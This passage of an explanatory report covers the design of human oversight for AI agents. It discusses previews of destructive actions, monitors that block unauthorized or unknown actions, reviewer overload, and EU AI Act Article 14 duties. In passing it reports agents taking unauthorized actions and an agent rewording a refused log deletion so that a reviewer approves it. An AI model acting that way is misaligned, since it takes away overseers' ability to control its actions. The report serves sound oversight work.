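For the directory of logs in the shared folder, a preview that someone could properly review might look like this.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact target | The full path of the log directory on the live server, and its owner |
| Current state | 214 files at 1:58 p.m., one of them a report that a colleague saved at noon |
| Change | All 214 files disappear, and anyone can restore them for 48 hours |
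| Uncertainty | The project still worked in one sandbox run, but nobody has measured how often such runs miss a problem |
| Not simulated | Programs on other machines, and anything that runs less than once a day |

The second row could have saved the colleague's report, and the last row might remind the engineer of the quarterly script. The screen should also quote the user's original instruction, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. Where possible, these facts should come from the tools and the file system rather than the agent's description.

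The last row is probably the easiest to leave out, because a preview looks more impressive without it. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that labels missing evidence "unknown" instead of counting it as safe. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, the runs in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking unknowns meant that only 77% of harmless tasks were completed. The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person, with a note of what is missing. This seems a better use of human attention than routine prompts, because a person may know something that isn't in any record.

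Reviewers also need to be able to say what they are refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing more clearly what an action would do and whether it can be undone, and letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an engineer who refuses a command to delete the logs may soon get a request to empty the directory instead.

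All of this has to stay short. One participant in He and colleagues' study called the plans "far, far too detailed", and many in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the amount to check overwhelming. The five rows above might fit on one screen, with the list of 214 files one click away.

### What EU law will require of human overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The rule probably wouldn't cover an agent that tidies a shared folder, but it could well cover one that screens job applicants.

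Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

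These duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU rules already regulate, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness may not be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about problems presumably didn't make them careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, although the gap remained after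 the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could measure the share its own reviewers catch by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that can't run, as Anthropic's vendor did. It would need a fair number of these tests, since catching 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.
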